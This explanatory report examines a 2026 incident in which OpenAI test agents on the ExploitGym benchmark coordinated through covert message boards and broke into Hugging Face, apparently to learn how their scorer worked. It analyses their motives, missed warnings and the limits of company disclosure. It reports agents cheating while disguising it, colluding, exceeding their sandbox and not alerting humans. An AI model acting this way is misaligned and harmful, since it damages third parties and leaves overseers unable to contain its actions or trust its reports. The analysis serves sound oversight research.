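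METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to hide them. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean either that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. Developers would need other evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning, to tell which.

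### The break-in at Hugging Face

GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in a more serious incident the following month. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must use a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called a "flag". OpenAI wanted to learn whether the models could exploit such weaknesses by themselves, and it used retrieval of the flag as a proxy for that ability. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

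METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. They got into the company's internal systems and obtained some private data. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

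Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join these discussions, perhaps partly because they had more time to find the messages.

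An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and it had little to lose by trying. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news article from October 2026, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They found that an agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Suppose that a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0 and a cheat succeeds with probability p. Cheating then has an expected value of p, which is better than giving up however small p is. If getting caught cost an extra c points, the expected value would be

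p − (1 − p)c

and cheating would pay only if p were greater than c/(1 + c). With c equal to 1, it would have to succeed more than half the time. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one of the causes. His explanation assumes that the agents were trying to get a high score.

### What the agents were looking for

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, OpenAI likewise wrote in its technical report that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's investigators read the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting, and concluded instead that the agents did not need to steal the flags. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to generate the right flag for any task.

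However, the agents had also read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on making a cheat look legitimate. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it. The company acknowledges that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. It still describes the search for solutions as "a primary driver" of the incident, but also writes that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. The two organisations therefore disagree more about emphasis than about the facts.

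METR's evidence about motives comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
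| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave both reasons, so these figures hardly distinguish between the two main explanations. METR also estimated each agent's primary motive. In about 60 per cent of cases it was to understand or reach the scorer, and in about 30 per cent it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. But an agent might read the record of another attempt to copy the solution or to see how the scorer had judged it.

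METR also had other AI agents, themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the motives, and its staff did not have time to check the results in detail. METR found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that they were deliberately misleading. It seems safe to conclude that the scorer was an important motive, but the 60 per cent is a rough estimate.

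### Whether the agents were seeking a score

If METR is right, the agents were doing more than looking for answers to submit. They may still have been seeking a high score, just as a student who thinks the examiner will check her working has a reason to find out what the examiner looks for. But they were acting on a mistaken idea of the scoring rule. Mathematical models of proxy failure usually assume that an optimiser knows exactly what its proxy rewards. Here a false belief about the proxy made the side effects worse, because agents that knew the real rule could have submitted their flags and stopped.

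Some behaviour is harder to explain as each agent seeking its own score. Agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to gather information for others. One did so after pressure from other agents, even though it could have kept working for much longer. But it believed that it had already disqualified itself by seeing the flag, so it may have thought it had nothing to lose. Another agent acted as a score-seeker would, cancelling its experiment minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit.

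More often, agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and METR did not notice any agent trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several cooperating agents, and believes the agents carried this habit into situations where it was not allowed. When the company later examined one of the research model's training runs, it found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also become more common, and had sometimes earned a reward. The agents may therefore have been repeating what had worked in training, rather than calculating what would raise their scores now.

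To prevent another attack, it helps to know whether the agents wanted to pass the tasks or acted out of habit or loyalty to the group. A developer could test this by running the tasks again and truthfully telling half of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, this would support the idea that they wanted to pass. If they kept helping one another break in, habit or loyalty would be a better explanation. METR could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

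According to OpenAI, some agents stopped considering their own tasks and looked for access and information that might help the group. Their goals may have changed. But most of the group's projects were still attempts to get past the ExploitGym scorer, so these agents may only have adopted a new way to pursue the same goal.

The agents generally knew that OpenAI had not authorised the attack. Many wrote that it was outside their task, and a few refused to take part for ethical reasons. But in about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

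### Who had seen the warnings

Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a shared message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded a shared service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents set up a new message board the next day.

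Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing these signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI replies in part that the leaders who handled the July failure were unaware of the message board and did not see why the communication mattered, but it accepts that some of the signs should have led to an earlier response. Someone who foresaw that agents might evade their restrictions might also not have foreseen that hundreds of them would attack another company. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild", so its scale seems to have surprised even a specialist.

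OpenAI later tested its models on ExploitGym with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. It found that their tendency to break into computer systems can fall by a factor of more than 100. This is the closest thing to a comparison group in the three cases, and it suggests that the test conditions mattered a great deal. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so we cannot tell which made the difference. It also says only that the tendency "can" fall this much, so we don't know how typical the result is.

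OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is less convincing as evidence about future incidents, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this one.

### What companies disclose and what they leave out

OpenAI controlled much of the information about all three cases. It wrote the account of the GPT-4o update. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR writes that this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

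For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, and it could remove confidential details from their report. Three investigators spent six days at its offices. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the text.

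The reports still have some value despite these arrangements. OpenAI's admissions about the testers' doubts over GPT-4o and the warnings it missed in May and June are fairly credible, because it had no obvious reason to invent them. Its claim that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the agents is less credible, since that claim protects the company's business.

The reports also do not establish how often such incidents happen. In November 2026, SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by NBC News, described California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state alleges that the threats were foreseeable and that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 public. If this is true, about two-thirds of the incidents were not made public. Financiarul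 cites Fortune's count of more than 100 such incidents across the leading AI companies.

Even a complete list would not give a rate, because we would also need to know how many tests passed without trouble. The number of agents does not help much either, because they did not act independently. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in July, and if there were 30,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were about 4 per cent. But a single agent's first message drew in hundreds of others, so for estimating how often this happens, the incident is closer to one case than to 1,200.

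Investigators would need much more access to find the causes. The Decoder summarises METR's proposal for a full inquiry into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would stop it. METR thinks the inquiry could take weeks or months.
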